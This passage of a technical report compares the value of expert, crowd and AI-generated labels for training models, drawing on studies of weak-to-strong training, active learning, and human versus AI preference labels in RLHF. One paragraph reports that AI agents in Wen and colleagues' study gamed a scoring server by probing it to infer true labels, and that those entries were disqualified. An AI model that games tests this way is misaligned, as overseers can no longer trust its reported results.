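| $17 | 60% | 63% | 100% | none |
| $65 | 70% | 75% | 100% | none |
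| $257 | 77% | 77% | 90% | about half |
| $1,025 | 82% | 84% | 30% | about 96% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 88% | 0% | all |

With a $257 budget, "90% weak" means roughly 1,200 weak labels and 135 expert ones, but the expert labels still account for about half the money. At $1,025, the weak labels cost only about $40.

The mixed regime also gives an estimate of the marginal rate of substitution, the number of weak labels needed to replace one expert label. If the best plan includes both kinds, the last dollar spent on each must help about equally, so the rate at that point is about ten. It is below ten for smaller budgets and above ten for larger ones.

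The boundaries between the regimes are not precise. Mallen and Belrose also charted average results over five tasks, including the three in the table. In that chart, the best plan was all weak labels up to $64, a mixture at $256 and $512, and all expert labels from $1,024. Because the tasks differ, the best plan in the table still includes some weak labels at $1,025. The best share can be hard to determine even for the same tasks. At $1,025, a variant that selected which examples the experts should label reached 82% with 90% weak labels, the same result as the plain method with 30%.

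Putting two examples in the prompt raised accuracy by up to five points at the same cost. Whether those examples had weak or expert labels made little difference, probably because they mainly show the model what kind of task it has. The labels used for training mattered much more. When a larger model supplied better weak labels, the mixed regime shrank because weak labels alone were good enough for more of the budgets.

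Larger student models need fewer expert labels. Mallen and Belrose tested this on MMLU questions, with weak labels that were 70% accurate. For Llama-3 8B, even 1,024 expert labels did not reliably elicit the model's knowledge, while 256 elicited most of it for the 70B version. GPT-4o mini reached 92% accuracy with ten examples, the minimum that OpenAI's training service accepts, and Mallen and Belrose found no budget at which weak labels were worth buying for it. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because OpenAI had already trained GPT-4o mini to answer questions and its service may train models differently. But the trend suggests that as models improve, developers should switch to expert labels at a lower budget, at least for tasks the model has already learned.

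Those tasks were all yes-or-no questions, and none could test whether a model was more than 99% reliable. At that level, expert labels might matter more because they settle the borderline cases, or less if the model already represents the right answers clearly.

*Self-Train, Then Buy* (2026) found that weak labels were still valuable with 200 human labels. It adapted hate-speech classifiers from one data set to another and measured AUC, the chance that a classifier gives a randomly chosen hateful post a higher score than a harmless one. With 200 human labels alone, the average AUC was 0.765. Adding labels that LLaMA-3 was confident about raised it to 0.865. Instead adding labels from BERT, an older and smaller model, raised it to 0.807, using only labels selected for agreement with LLaMA-3. The quality of the weak labels mattered less with 2,000 human labels, as the gap between the two sources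 shrank from 0.058 to 0.013.

### Expert labels missing from the count

Mallen and Belrose counted the labels they used for validation towards the budget, which many earlier papers did not. But they left out the 8,000 true labels per task that their small model had to train on before it could supply any weak labels. At $1 each, those would cost $8,000, almost twice the largest budget in the table.

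The small model labelled up to 50,500 new examples per task, so spreading its training cost over them would add about 16 cents to each weak label. A weak label would then cost 26 cents instead of 10, and the price ratio would fall from ten to less than four. The small model also labelled the 8,000 examples it had trained on, and those labels were probably more accurate than the rest.

Burns and colleagues trained their supervisors on true labels too. This is reasonable for their purpose, since the small model represents a person who already partly understands the task. It is also reasonable for a developer who already has a suitable labeller or can use one for many projects. A developer starting from nothing would usually do better to train the large model directly on the 8,000 true labels.

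True labels can also affect the result by deciding when training stops. On the language tasks, Burns and colleagues found that choosing the stopping point with true labels instead of weak ones raised the gap recovered by about 10 percentage points. They treated this as cheating, but it would be legitimate for a developer who can afford a few hundred expert labels and includes them in the cost.

In Wen and colleagues' study, the agents had no direct access to the true labels of the training or test examples, but they could submit unlimited predictions to a server and see how much of the gap they had recovered. Each score gave them a little information about the true labels. Some agents trained models from many random starting points and kept whichever scored best. Others changed one prediction at a time and used the change in score to learn that example's correct label. Anthropic says the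 researchers disqualified the entries that gamed the test, and the results on mathematics and coding suggest that the best method did more than exploit the scores. But a developer with no true labels could not have computed the scores that guided the search for that method.

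## Choosing which items the experts label

Most of the expert labels so far went to items drawn at random. But nearly all of the medicines assistant's answers are plainly safe, and a model learns very little when a pharmacist confirms that one more is safe. Active learning sends the pharmacist the answers whose labels should improve the model most, so one well-chosen label can be worth many random ones.

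MIT's *Growing or Compressing Datasets*, a set of lecture notes, describes the usual loop. The developer trains a model on a few labelled items and uses it to score every unlabelled item by how informative its label is likely to be. Experts label the top-scoring items, and the developer retrains the model on the larger set. This repeats until the budget runs out or the model is accurate enough on a separate labelled set.

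In *uncertainty sampling*, the score is the model's uncertainty. One measure is entropy, −Σ p log p, where p is the model's probability for each possible label. With two labels and base-2 logarithms, an answer with a 50% predicted probability of being dangerous scores 1. An answer at 10% scores 0.47, and one at 1% scores 0.08.

Retraining a large model after every label takes a lot of compute, so developers usually buy labels in batches. The items the model is least certain about may then be near-copies of each other, such as forty versions of one question about ibuprofen. Developers therefore also choose batches for diversity, for example by picking a small set of items so that every unlabelled item is close to a labelled one.

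### Searching for a boundary

Suppose a medicine is safe up to some dose between 0 and 1,000 mg, and a pharmacist can say whether any dose is safe. Random checks help only when a dose falls near the limit. In a binary search, the pharmacist starts at 500 mg. If that dose is unsafe, the limit is lower, so the pharmacist checks 250 mg next. Each check halves the remaining range, and seven checks narrow it to about 8 mg.

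Zhu (2023), in *Interactive Machine Learning*, uses this kind of threshold as the standard example of what active learning can save. To reach an error of ε, random sampling needs about 1/ε labels and binary search needs about log(1/ε). Ignoring constants, that gives:

| Target error | Random labels | Chosen labels | Random labels per chosen label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 7 | 14 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 100 |
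| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 20 | 50,000 |

The search works because each check shows whether to try a higher or lower dose next. If a medicine instead works only within a narrow band of doses, a check outside the band doesn't show this. When the band covers a fraction ε of the range, finding it takes about 1/ε checks, so the search no longer saves checks.

Rare failures cause the same difficulty. If 2% of the assistant's answers are dangerous, a pharmacist has to check 50 random answers, on average, to find the first one. A cheap signal can speed this up. In the evaluation example, about a quarter of the answers the judge model flags are dangerous. A pharmacist who checked only flagged answers would find a dangerous one in about four checks, but would never see the kinds of danger that the judge misses.

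### When noise and mismatch remove the gain

A single wrong answer can send a binary search into the wrong half of the range. If each answer is right 70% of the time and errors are independent, the majority of 21 answers is wrong only about 3% of the time. Repetition means each step needs more answers, but the number of steps still grows only with log(1/ε). According to Zhu, reductions in labelling this large usually require both a simple model type and favourable noise, such as error rates that stay clearly below 50% on every item.

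Mismatch between the model and the task does more damage. The safe dose might depend on the patient's kidneys, which a model with a single threshold ignores. Even the best threshold is then wrong for some fraction η of cases. Let ε now be the error beyond that unavoidable part, and let d measure how flexible the type of model is. Random sampling takes about dη/ε² labels. *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning* (Hanneke, 2025) proved that choosing which cases to label in the best possible way multiplies this number by a factor proportional to η, which gives about dη²/ε². Both numbers quadruple when ε halves, so choosing the cases no longer gives a logarithmic saving.

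A factor of η remains. If the best available model is wrong 10% of the time, a chosen label is worth about ten random ones, however small ε gets. If it is wrong 1% of the time, a chosen label is worth about a hundred. These rough figures ignore constants and smaller terms, and the smaller terms can dominate when the first task is to find a rare case. Hanneke's proof establishes a gain of this kind for every type of model, which had long been in doubt. In 2023, Price and Zhou still wrote in *A Competitive Algorithm for Agnostic Active Learning* that active learning offers little or no improvement for some types of model and data.

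Uncertainty sampling can also waste labels on items where the right answer is close to a coin toss, because the model stays uncertain about these however many labels it gets. Zhu lets the model abstain, with a penalty slightly smaller than that for a random guess. The algorithm then doesn't have to decide these items, and it regains the logarithmic saving in labels without assuming low noise. But a medicines assistant that abstains passes the question to a pharmacist, so some of the expert time saved on labelling is spent answering questions for as long as the assistant is in use.

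Labels on chosen items can also misrepresent the full set. If pharmacists check only borderline answers, they may find 40% of them dangerous when the true share among all answers is 2%. *Agnostic Active Learning Without Constraints* (2010) corrects for this by dividing each label by the probability of choosing its item, the same kind of weighting that Sargent and colleagues applied to chatbot votes. The weighted labels give unbiased estimates of error, even for a different type of model from the one used to choose the items, though a few very large weights can make the estimates unstable.

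Developers often can't tell in advance whether this will be worth the effort. *Reassessing Active Learning Adoption in Contemporary NLP* (2025) surveyed people who work on language processing. Respondents expected active learning to remain relevant, but named the same three obstacles as in a survey over 15 years earlier: complicated setup, inadequate tools and uncertain savings.

### Google's advertising-safety study

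Krause and Chang (2025), in *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, describe a method from Google for detecting ads that break its policies. A language model first labels a large set of ads using a written description of, say, clickbait. The method then groups similar ads within each label and finds where a "clickbait" group overlaps with a "benign" one. From each overlap, it sends experts pairs of ads that are very similar but have different labels. If there are too many pairs, it favours those that cover more of the data. It splits the expert labels at random, using some to test the model and the rest to train it further, then repeats the cycle.

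Krause and Chang measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

(observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The judge that flagged 5% of answers at random would have a kappa of 0, even though it agreed with the experts on 90.5% of answers. If two raters each flag 5% of ads and agree on 98%, their kappa is 0.79.

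The experiment used two small language models, Gemini Nano-1 with 1.8 billion parameters and Nano-2 with 3.25 billion. Each learned an easier and a harder task, once from about 100,000 crowd labels and once from 250 to 450 ads that experts had labelled. The scores are kappas between the models and the experts:

| Task | Model | Trained on crowd labels | Trained on selected expert labels |
|---|---|---|---|
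| Easier | Nano-1 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Easier | Nano-2 | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| Harder | Nano-1 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Harder | Nano-2 | 0.23 | 0.38 |

For Nano-1, the two data sets gave nearly equal results, which implies about 220 crowd labels per expert-labelled ad on the easier task and 400 on the harder one. Two experts rated each ad, so the rates are about 110 and 200 crowd labels per expert judgement. These figures are shaky because Nano-1 may have been too weak for the tasks, in which case much less of either kind of data might have given the same scores.

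Expert labels were worth more with the larger model, Nano-2. Training it on 100,000 crowd labels gave much lower scores than training it on a few hundred expert-labelled ads. The exchange rates at the higher scores are therefore above 220 and 400 crowd labels per expert label, and perhaps no number of crowd labels would be enough. This fits Mallen and Belrose's finding that larger models gain more from label quality. But no model came close to the experts' agreement with each other, which was 0.81 on the easier task and 0.78 on the harder one.

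The comparison changed both how the ads were selected and who labeled them, so it can't show how much of the gain came from each. It also raised the share of policy-breaking ads from about 5% to 40%. Separating the effects would take at least two more conditions, one with crowd labels on the selected ads and one with expert labels on ads chosen in a simpler way.

There is some evidence for each explanation. Fewer than 1% of ads in Google's ordinary traffic are clickbait, so 450 random ads would contain about four examples at most, too few to learn much from. Finding more examples was therefore essential, though a simple filter might have found some of them. As for label quality, the crowd's kappa with the experts was only 0.59 on the easier task and 0.41 on the harder one. Krause and Chang also report that expert labels reliably beat crowd labels only when the experts' agreement with each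 other is above 0.8. However, they measured agreement on the selected ads, which are unusually hard to label, so the crowd labels were probably better on ordinary ads. Testing the models on selected ads may also have favoured the ones trained on similar ads.

This experiment reduced the number of training examples by a factor of 220 to 400. The "10,000x" in the title refers instead to larger models in Google's production systems, which Krause and Chang say used up to four orders of magnitude less data with the same or better quality. They give no data-set sizes or scores for those systems, so the claim can't be turned into an exchange rate.

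### Labels from the person who defined the concept

An earlier Google study, *Agile Modeling* (Stretcu, Vendrow and colleagues, 2023), comes closer to isolating the effect of who does the labelling. In it, 14 volunteers built image classifiers for concepts such as "gourmet tuna" and "stop sign". Each volunteer decided what the concept meant. One, for instance, counted only real stop signs in traffic, not drawings or posters. The volunteers first labelled 100 images, then 100 more in each of five rounds of uncertainty sampling. The whole process took about 24 minutes.

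Crowd workers then followed the same procedure, using instructions the volunteers had written. On the seven harder concepts, 600 labels from the volunteers produced better classifiers than 3,000 from the crowd, so the exchange rate was more than five crowd labels per label from the concept's owner. The owners' advantage was smaller for concepts that everyone understands the same way.

The volunteers also labelled the test images, so the crowd lost points wherever its idea of gourmet tuna differed from the volunteer's. That is a reasonable standard for a personal classifier. For a company's safety policy, the closest equivalent to the volunteer is whoever wrote the policy, and a subject expert who reads it differently could lose points as the crowd did.

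### Human and AI labels for TikTok comments

In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) varied the selection method and the source of the labels separately. They trained small classifiers to detect hostility towards immigrants in German comments on political parties' TikTok accounts. A language model first reduced 278,000 comments to about 26,000 that mentioned immigration. Crowd workers labelled 5,000 of these, and GPT-5.2 and the open model Qwen3.5 labelled the whole pool.

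The human labels for training came from single crowd workers, so the study compares two cheap signals. For testing, the researchers used the majority vote of at least three workers. A domain expert who relabelled 120 test comments agreed with the majority on 88% of them, with a kappa of 0.73. The table shows macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for hostile and other comments:

| Training labels | Labelling cost | ModernGBERT classifier | Range over four classifiers |
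|---|---|---|---|
| 530 human, random | $44 | 0.677 | 0.677–0.702 |
| 530 human, uncertainty sampling | $44 | 0.703 | 0.703–0.714 |
| 3,800 human | $316 | 0.726 | 0.725–0.740 |
| 3,800 GPT-5.2 | $4.10 | 0.760 | 0.724–0.760 |
| 24,774 GPT-5.2 | $28 | 0.771 | 0.718–0.771 |

At 3,800 labels, one GPT-5.2 label was about as useful as one crowd label and cost about 1/77 as much. Three of the four classifiers did better with GPT-5.2 labels for the full pool than with 3,800 human labels. For the fourth, adding the extra AI labels lowered the score from 0.736 to 0.718.

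Uncertainty sampling with human labels raised the final score by 1.6 points on average. With AI labels, the average gain was half a point or less, and some classifiers got worse. Hakimi and colleagues conclude that none of the four selection methods they tried reliably beat random sampling. They think the initial filter had already done most of the useful selection, so the result may not apply to an unfiltered pool. Google's method, by contrast, started from traffic in which violations were very rare.

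The AI labels worked well partly because the researchers split the task into two questions, asking whether the comment refers to immigrants or immigration policy and whether it portrays these groups negatively. At 3,800 labels, this improved the classifiers trained on GPT-5.2's labels by 2 to 5 points compared with a single question. Crowd workers had also agreed poorly in a pilot that used a single question.

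Classifiers with similar scores can make different errors. Those trained on human labels wrongly flagged 2.1 harmless comments for every hostile one they missed. The ratio was 2.2 with GPT-5.2's labels and 3.2 with Qwen3.5's. Each AI model flagged about 50 percentage points more of the comments about border control than people did, but there were too few of these comments to affect the overall scores much.

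The classifiers trained on AI labels were also more confident when they were wrong. Depending on the classifier, 2–14% of errors had a confidence above 90% after training on human labels, compared with 11–30% after training on GPT-5.2 labels and 21–39% after training on Qwen3.5 labels. A moderation team that reviews only low-confidence cases would miss these errors, and so would uncertainty sampling.

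### Accepting confident AI labels with a limit on errors

The method in *Probably Approximately Correct Labels* also sends experts the uncertain items, but it first measures how often the AI is confidently wrong. It is designed to label a whole data set so that, with a chosen probability such as 95%, at most a chosen share of the labels, such as 5%, are wrong.

Suppose a company wants to label 10,000 items. Experts first label a random 500. The company then considers accepting every AI label with an uncertainty below 20%. If 20 of the 500 AI labels are below this cutoff and wrong, the estimated error for the whole data set is 4%, since experts will label everything else. But the 95% upper limit on that estimate is 5.4%, which is too high. With a stricter cutoff of 15%, perhaps only 15 of the AI labels are below the cutoff and wrong, and the upper limit is 4.3%, which is low enough. The company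 accepts the AI labels below this cutoff and sends the remaining items to the experts.

Testing many cutoffs does not weaken the guarantee, because the error can only grow as the cutoff rises. The company can end up with more than 5% error only if it accepts the first cutoff at which the true error exceeds 5%. With a valid upper limit, this happens at most 5% of the time. The guarantee holds even if the AI's uncertainty scores are useless, but the experts then have to label more items.

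The paper tested this with GPT-4o on three text tasks and an older vision model on photographs from ImageNet, using the 5% limit:

| Task | Errors with AI labels alone | Expert labels saved | AI labels per expert label saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political bias of articles | 38% | 14% | 7.2 |
| Headlines' stance on global warming | 25% | 28% | 3.6 |
| Misinformation | 19% | 18% | 5.5 |
| Photographs | 22% | 60% | 1.7 |

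The AI made about as many errors on photographs as on misinformation, but it saved over three times as many expert labels on photographs. The savings depend on how well the uncertainty scores separate right answers from wrong ones, and GPT-4o's stated confidence separated them less well. A fixed cutoff is therefore risky. Accepting every label with an uncertainty below 10% led to errors of 3% on political bias, 7% on misinformation and 10% on global warming.

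Better uncertainty scores save more labels. Adjusting GPT-4o's scores to match its actual accuracy on different groups of news sources raised the saving in expert labels for political bias from 14% to 17%. Adding a second model helped much more. Claude 3.7 Sonnet alone saved 8%, but a system that learned which of the two models to trust on each article, and how much, saved 42%. Training that system takes some additional expert labels.

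A limit on average error works poorly for rare dangers. If 2% of the assistant's answers are dangerous, calling every answer safe meets a 5% limit. The company could instead count only missed dangers as errors and set the limit far below 2%, but proving it had met that limit would take many checks. Even if 300 random checks found no missed dangers, the 95% upper confidence bound on missed dangers would be about 1% of all answers, or half of the dangerous ones.

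## Preference labels for language models: human, AI and mixed

The experts so far have judged one item at a time, but language model developers often ask for comparisons. A *preference label* records which of two responses to the same prompt a rater preferred. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that the chosen response only has to be better than the alternative shown, and both may be wrong. If both of the medicines assistant's answers recommend a dangerous dose, a pharmacist can still pick the clearer one, and the label will not record the danger.

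### How choices become rewards

The *Bradley–Terry model* gives every response a number, its reward, and uses the rewards to predict people's choices:

P(A preferred to B) = e^(reward of A) / (e^(reward of A) + e^(reward of B))

The chance that a response is chosen depends only on the gap between the two rewards. With no gap, each response has a 50% chance. The response with the higher reward has a 73% chance when the gap is 1, 88% when it is 2 and 98% when it is 4. Adding ten points to both rewards doesn't change these chances, so comparisons alone can't show whether either response is good.

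RLHF usually has three stages. Developers first train a pretrained model on examples of good responses. Raters then compare pairs of responses, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. Its loss is the negative natural log of the probability it gave to the response the rater chose. The loss is 0.31 if that probability was 73% and 1.31 if it was 27%. In the last stage, the language model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty usually keeps the language model from becoming too different from the model produced by the first stage.

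Labels are used only in the second stage, and they affect the language model through the reward model's scores for new responses that no rater has compared. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) trains the language model directly on the labelled pairs, without a separate reward model. Both methods can use labels from a pharmacist, a crowd worker or an AI, or labels that the developer has inferred from user logs.

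### Matching 200,000 labels with 20,000

Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, compared four ways of collecting and using preference labels at Google DeepMind. They trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on up to 200,000 prompts, with one comparison per prompt, and measured how often a rater would prefer its responses to the starting model's.

In *offline* training, the starting model writes all the response pairs. The reward model learns from the preference labels on those pairs, and the language model then trains against that reward model. The labels therefore cover only the kinds of response that the starting model writes, but the trained model may write very different ones.

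*Periodic* training partly fixes this. After every 25,600 choices, the latest language model writes the next set of pairs, and both models train again from their starting points on all the choices so far. More frequent rounds work better but need more computation.

*Online* training updates both models after every 64 choices instead of starting again. Earlier online methods improved for a while and then collapsed. Asghari and colleagues kept the model improving by adding a small positive number, which they call an "affirmative nudge", to each response's training signal. Without the nudge, the signal is the predicted chance that the response beats its rival, minus one half, so a response with a 70% chance gets +0.2 and its rival gets −0.2.

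The fourth method also chooses which responses to compare. It adds 100 small networks to the reward model, each starting from different random weights. For each prompt, the language model writes 16 responses, which make 120 possible pairs. Every network predicts the outcome of every pair, and the rater sees the pair on which the predictions vary most.

Selecting pairs by the variance of the networks' predictions avoids a problem with ordinary uncertainty sampling, which also picks pairs that are simply ties. If all 100 networks give a response a 50% chance of being preferred, they all predict a tie and the variance is zero. If half give it 10% and half give it 90%, the average is still 50%, but the variance is 0.16 and a label would help show which half is right. For one prompt about the sentiment of a comment, the least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the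 most informative was "positive" and "Neutral."

Training with this method on fewer than 20,000 choices matched offline training on 200,000. Asghari and colleagues put the gains from earlier active methods at two to five times.

### The projected thousandfold gain

They also predicted that a million choices with their method would match a billion with offline training. To get this figure, they fitted a curve to each method's win rate:

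w(n) = 1 − 0.5 × (n/a)^(−b)

Here n is the number of choices. At n = a, the trained model wins 50% of the time against the starting model. Beyond that, the gap between its win rate and 100% shrinks as a power of n, at a rate set by b. If two methods have different values of b, the ratio between the amounts of data they need to reach the same win rate keeps growing as that win rate rises.

A gain of 10 at 20,000 choices and 1,000 at a million implies that b is about 2.2 times as large for the new method as for offline training. The figures in between follow from that ratio:

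| Choices with the new method | Gain | Offline choices needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 10 | 200,000 |
| 100,000 | about 66 | about 6.6 million |
| 200,000 | about 150 | about 30 million |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1 billion |

Only the first row is close to a measurement. A billion is 5,000 times the number of choices in the experiment, so small errors in b change the result a lot. If the ratio were 2 instead of 2.2, the gain at a million choices would be about 500. The formula also assumes that both methods approach a 100% win rate. If offline training levels off earlier, no number of offline choices will match the new method.

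A simulator built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had learned from real human feedback, made all the choices in the experiment in place of human raters. It also scored the final models, so the result shows how quickly each method learns to score well with the simulator, and the evaluation would not reveal any bias in the simulator's choices. The simulator draws its choices from the Bradley–Terry model, exactly as the reward models assume, but real raters may not follow that pattern. Asghari and colleagues argue that the results are likely to hold for people because the simulator is much larger than the models it trained and therefore has complex preferences.

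Even so, the same simulator labelled the pairs for every method, so the tenfold gain came from how the methods chose and used the comparisons. The exchange rate therefore depends partly on the training algorithm. Suppose ten AI labels replace one human label when both are used offline. A better algorithm that makes each human label ten times as useful raises the rate to 100 if it does nothing for the AI labels, but leaves it at ten if it improves them equally.

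The algorithm also affects which labels are practical. Collecting 20,000 choices in batches of 64 takes over 300 rounds, and training has to wait for the raters in each one. An AI can label a batch within seconds, but a team of pharmacists may need days.

### When choosing pairs doesn't help

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found little or no benefit from choosing which pairs to label instead of picking them at random. The researchers trained four models of up to 7 billion parameters with online DPO, using AI judges as raters. Their selection method took about 20 times as long per cycle as random selection and didn't produce consistently higher win rates.

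This doesn't contradict the gain from online training, because both arms of their experiment were online. Their selection rule was also very different from that of Asghari and colleagues, who picked the pairs on which their networks disagreed. It picked the prompts on which the language model's responses were most varied, then the pairs with the largest gap in that model's own implied rewards. Under the Bradley–Terry model, those are the pairs whose outcome the language model predicts most confidently.

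Active selection sometimes made training more stable. When Oh and colleagues trained Gemma-2B to be harmless with two of the judges, random selection reduced its accuracy on general benchmarks by 10 to 12 points on average, because some runs collapsed. With active selection, accuracy barely changed.

A third result falls in between. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, encouraged the model to explore kinds of response that past comparisons had covered poorly. After three rounds, its win rate over the starting model was 74.1% on one set of prompts and 92.8% on another, compared with 72.5% and 91.2% for ordinary online DPO. A reward model again supplied the labels. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that many selection methods use criteria from classical experimental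 design that don't suit comparisons. The size of the gain may therefore depend heavily on the selection rule.

### AI labels in place of human ones

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, tested whether AI labels can replace human ones. RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback. They trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 twice on each of three tasks, once with human preferences and once with those of a much larger PaLM 2. People then judged the finished models:

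| Measure | Human labels | AI labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: preferred to the starting model's | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful dialogue: preferred to the starting model's | 64% | 63% |
| Harmless dialogue: share of responses rated harmless | 76% | 88% |
| Reward model's accuracy on summaries | 79.3% | 74.2% |
| Reward model's accuracy on helpful dialogue | 76.0% | 67.8% |
| Reward model's accuracy on harmless dialogue | 72.1% | 69.7% |

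On the first two tasks, the finished models were about equally good, so one AI label was worth about one human label. But the reward models trained on AI labels were worse at predicting human choices. A developer who measured the exchange rate by reward model accuracy would conclude that AI labels were worth less.

Reward-model accuracy was also misleading when Lee and colleagues compared two prompts for the AI labeller. The more detailed prompt produced a less accurate reward model than the simpler one (74.2% against 77.9%), yet people preferred the summaries from the detailed prompt's final model 59% of the time.

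The human labels came from ordinary annotators, so the experiment compares two cheap signals and doesn't show how many AI labels would replace one from an expert such as a pharmacist. Lee and colleagues also didn't report results for smaller amounts of data, so far fewer labels of either kind might have worked as well.

### What the labels cost

Using 2023 prices, Lee and colleagues estimated that an AI label cost $0.06 and a human label $0.67. The AI figure used GPT-4's prices, although PaLM 2 did the labelling, and assumed 830 tokens of input and 61 of output per comparison. The model judged each comparison twice, with the responses in opposite orders, because models tend to favour one position. The smallest PaLM 2 picked the same position both times in 56% of comparisons, and the largest in 18%. The human figure assumed an average of 304 words per label, at a Google service's price of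 about $0.11 per 50 words.

The price ratio was therefore about 11, and it is now often much higher. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) estimates that human preference labels cost $1.30 to $1.55 each. When open-weight models write the responses and choose between them, each comparison costs about one cent for helpfulness and two cents for summaries. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) shows how much the choice of AI matters. For its task of labelling opinions in text, three crowd labels per example cost £0.41, or about $0.55.

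| Comparison | Human cost | AI cost | Price ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, summaries, 2023 prices | $0.67 | $0.06 | 11 |
| *Human or Synthetic?*, summaries | $1.30–1.55 | $0.019 | 67–80 |
| *Human or Synthetic?*, helpfulness | $1.30–1.55 | $0.010 | 127–152 |
| *Annotation Quality*, GPT-5.2 Pro | $0.55 for three labels | $0.36 | 1.5 |
| *Annotation Quality*, self-hosted model | $0.55 for three labels | at most $0.0025 | at least 220 |

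In the last comparison, a crowd label cost about $0.18, half as much as a label from GPT-5.2 Pro. AI labels can therefore be worse value than crowd labels when a task needs an expensive model.

### Mixing human and AI labels

Lee and colleagues also trained a reward model on human and AI labels together. People preferred the resulting summaries to those of the starting model 71% of the time, compared with 74% when the reward model was trained on human labels alone. The difference was not statistically significant, so adding AI labels to a full set of human ones had no clear benefit. Lee and colleagues suggest that other ways of combining the labels might work better, such as training on AI labels first and human labels afterwards, or using many more AI labels than human ones.

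Developers can also divide the labeling between humans and AI by the quality being judged. According to *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025), the first RLAIF system used AI labels for harmlessness and human labels for helpfulness.

The Manning edition of *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives a rule of thumb that human preferences are noisier but less biased than AI preferences, which helps to explain why the two might complement each other. If so, AI labels should be good value at first, but their errors will not average out as more are collected. Academic experiments find that the two kinds of label perform comparably, yet the textbook reports that leading AI companies still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. The mix of human and AI preferences behind their latest models is not public.

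### Sending only the hard cases to people

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, tried to match full human annotation by having people correct only the comparisons that an AI was likely to get wrong. RLTHF stands for reinforcement learning from targeted human feedback. The method works as follows:

1. GPT-4o labels the pairs, and a reward model trains on its labels.
2. The method ranks the pairs by how strongly the reward model agrees with GPT-4o's labels. Where it disagrees with a label it was trained on, the label is probably wrong or the pair is hard.
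3. The method reverses the labels with the strongest disagreement automatically. People label the next pairs up the ranking.
4. A new reward model trains on the human labels, each counted four times, and on the AI labels that look reliable. It leaves out many of the doubtful ones, and the cycle repeats.

To save labels, Xu and colleagues ran this on a quarter of the data, and the last reward model then labelled the whole set. They used human labels for 6% of the pairs in a set of chatbot dialogues and 7% in a set of summaries, or about 9,700 and 6,500 labels. They then trained small language models on the results. The table shows how often a judge preferred each model's responses to those of its starting model:

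| Training labels | Dialogues | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o plus 6–7% random human labels | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| "Human" labels for every pair | 55.7% | 60.2% |
| Original human labels for every pair | 51.0% | 59.4% |

RLTHF appears to beat full human annotation with about a fifteenth of the labels. But Xu and colleagues had altered the "human" labels in the fourth row. They considered the original data too noisy, so they trained a reward model on all of it and reversed every label that didn't match the model's prediction, which changed 25% of the dialogue labels and 20% of the summary labels. They used the altered labels as the truth in all their experiments, including as the human labels supplied to RLTHF.

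Each of those "human" labels therefore contained information from the entire human-labelled data set. A developer who bought only 6% of the labels could not have made the same corrections. The alteration also made the labels easier for a reward model to predict. Accuracy on the dialogues reached 91.8% with RLTHF, compared with 72% to 76% for Lee and colleagues' reward models, which learned from unaltered human labels in the same collection of dialogues.

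Xu and colleagues can reasonably defend their changes because the altered labels produced better language models than the originals did, which suggests that the changes corrected more errors than they introduced. They also argue that people would make fewer mistakes if they had fewer pairs to label. If so, the altered labels might resemble those of careful experts, but testing this would require new expert labels.

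RLTHF also had a low standard to beat. On the dialogues, a model trained on all the original human labels barely beat its starting model. On the summaries, GPT-4o's labels alone were within a point of either set of human labels, so people could add little.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged the responses instead of people. Because it comes from a different company than GPT-4o, it was less likely to favour responses shaped by GPT-4o's labels, but the scores still depend on its own preferences. With 4,000 test prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 0.8 points, so leads of 2.4 and 2.1 points over the altered human labels are not conclusive.

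The stronger evidence supports the way RLTHF uses its labels. In a test on dialogues labelled by GPT-4o mini, the reward model reached 75.7% accuracy after five rounds without human labels. Adding human labels alone gave 75.8%, because thousands of wrong AI labels outnumbered them. Giving the human labels extra weight and removing doubtful AI labels raised accuracy to 87.7%.

### What noisy preferences do to a model

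If a quarter of preference labels really are wrong, the balanced-class formula from earlier implies that it takes about four of these noisy labels to replace one clean label. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a version of DPO that corrects for labels flipped at a known rate, using the same formula as van Rooyen and Williamson's corrected loss. According to the textbook, real error rates are mostly between 5% and 20%, which would mean 1.2 to 2.8 noisy labels per clean one.

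Without a correction, random label flips make a reward model underestimate the reward gap between responses. Suppose 20% of labels are flipped. A response with a true reward advantage of 4 should win 98% of comparisons but wins only 79%, so the model will estimate an advantage of 1.3. A true advantage of 1 shrinks to about 0.6. With enough data, the model can still rank the responses correctly, but it underestimates large gaps the most.

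Errors that depend on the responses are more harmful. If raters often choose the longer answer by mistake, the reward model may rank a long, poor answer above a short, good one, and extra labels will not fix the order. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) tested flips that were more likely on some pairs than on others. Standard DPO got worse quickly as the share of flipped labels rose, while methods with general corrections held up moderately well. The paper's method, which estimates the chance of a flip for each pair from features such as length, performed consistently as the share rose.

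However, a label that goes against the majority may not be an error. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) notes that reward models usually treat each label as a random draw from a population's preferences. If 60% of people prefer one response, 40% of honest labels will favour the other. Reversing those labels, as Xu and colleagues' alteration could do, would make a close preference look unanimous.

### Whose preferences to ask for

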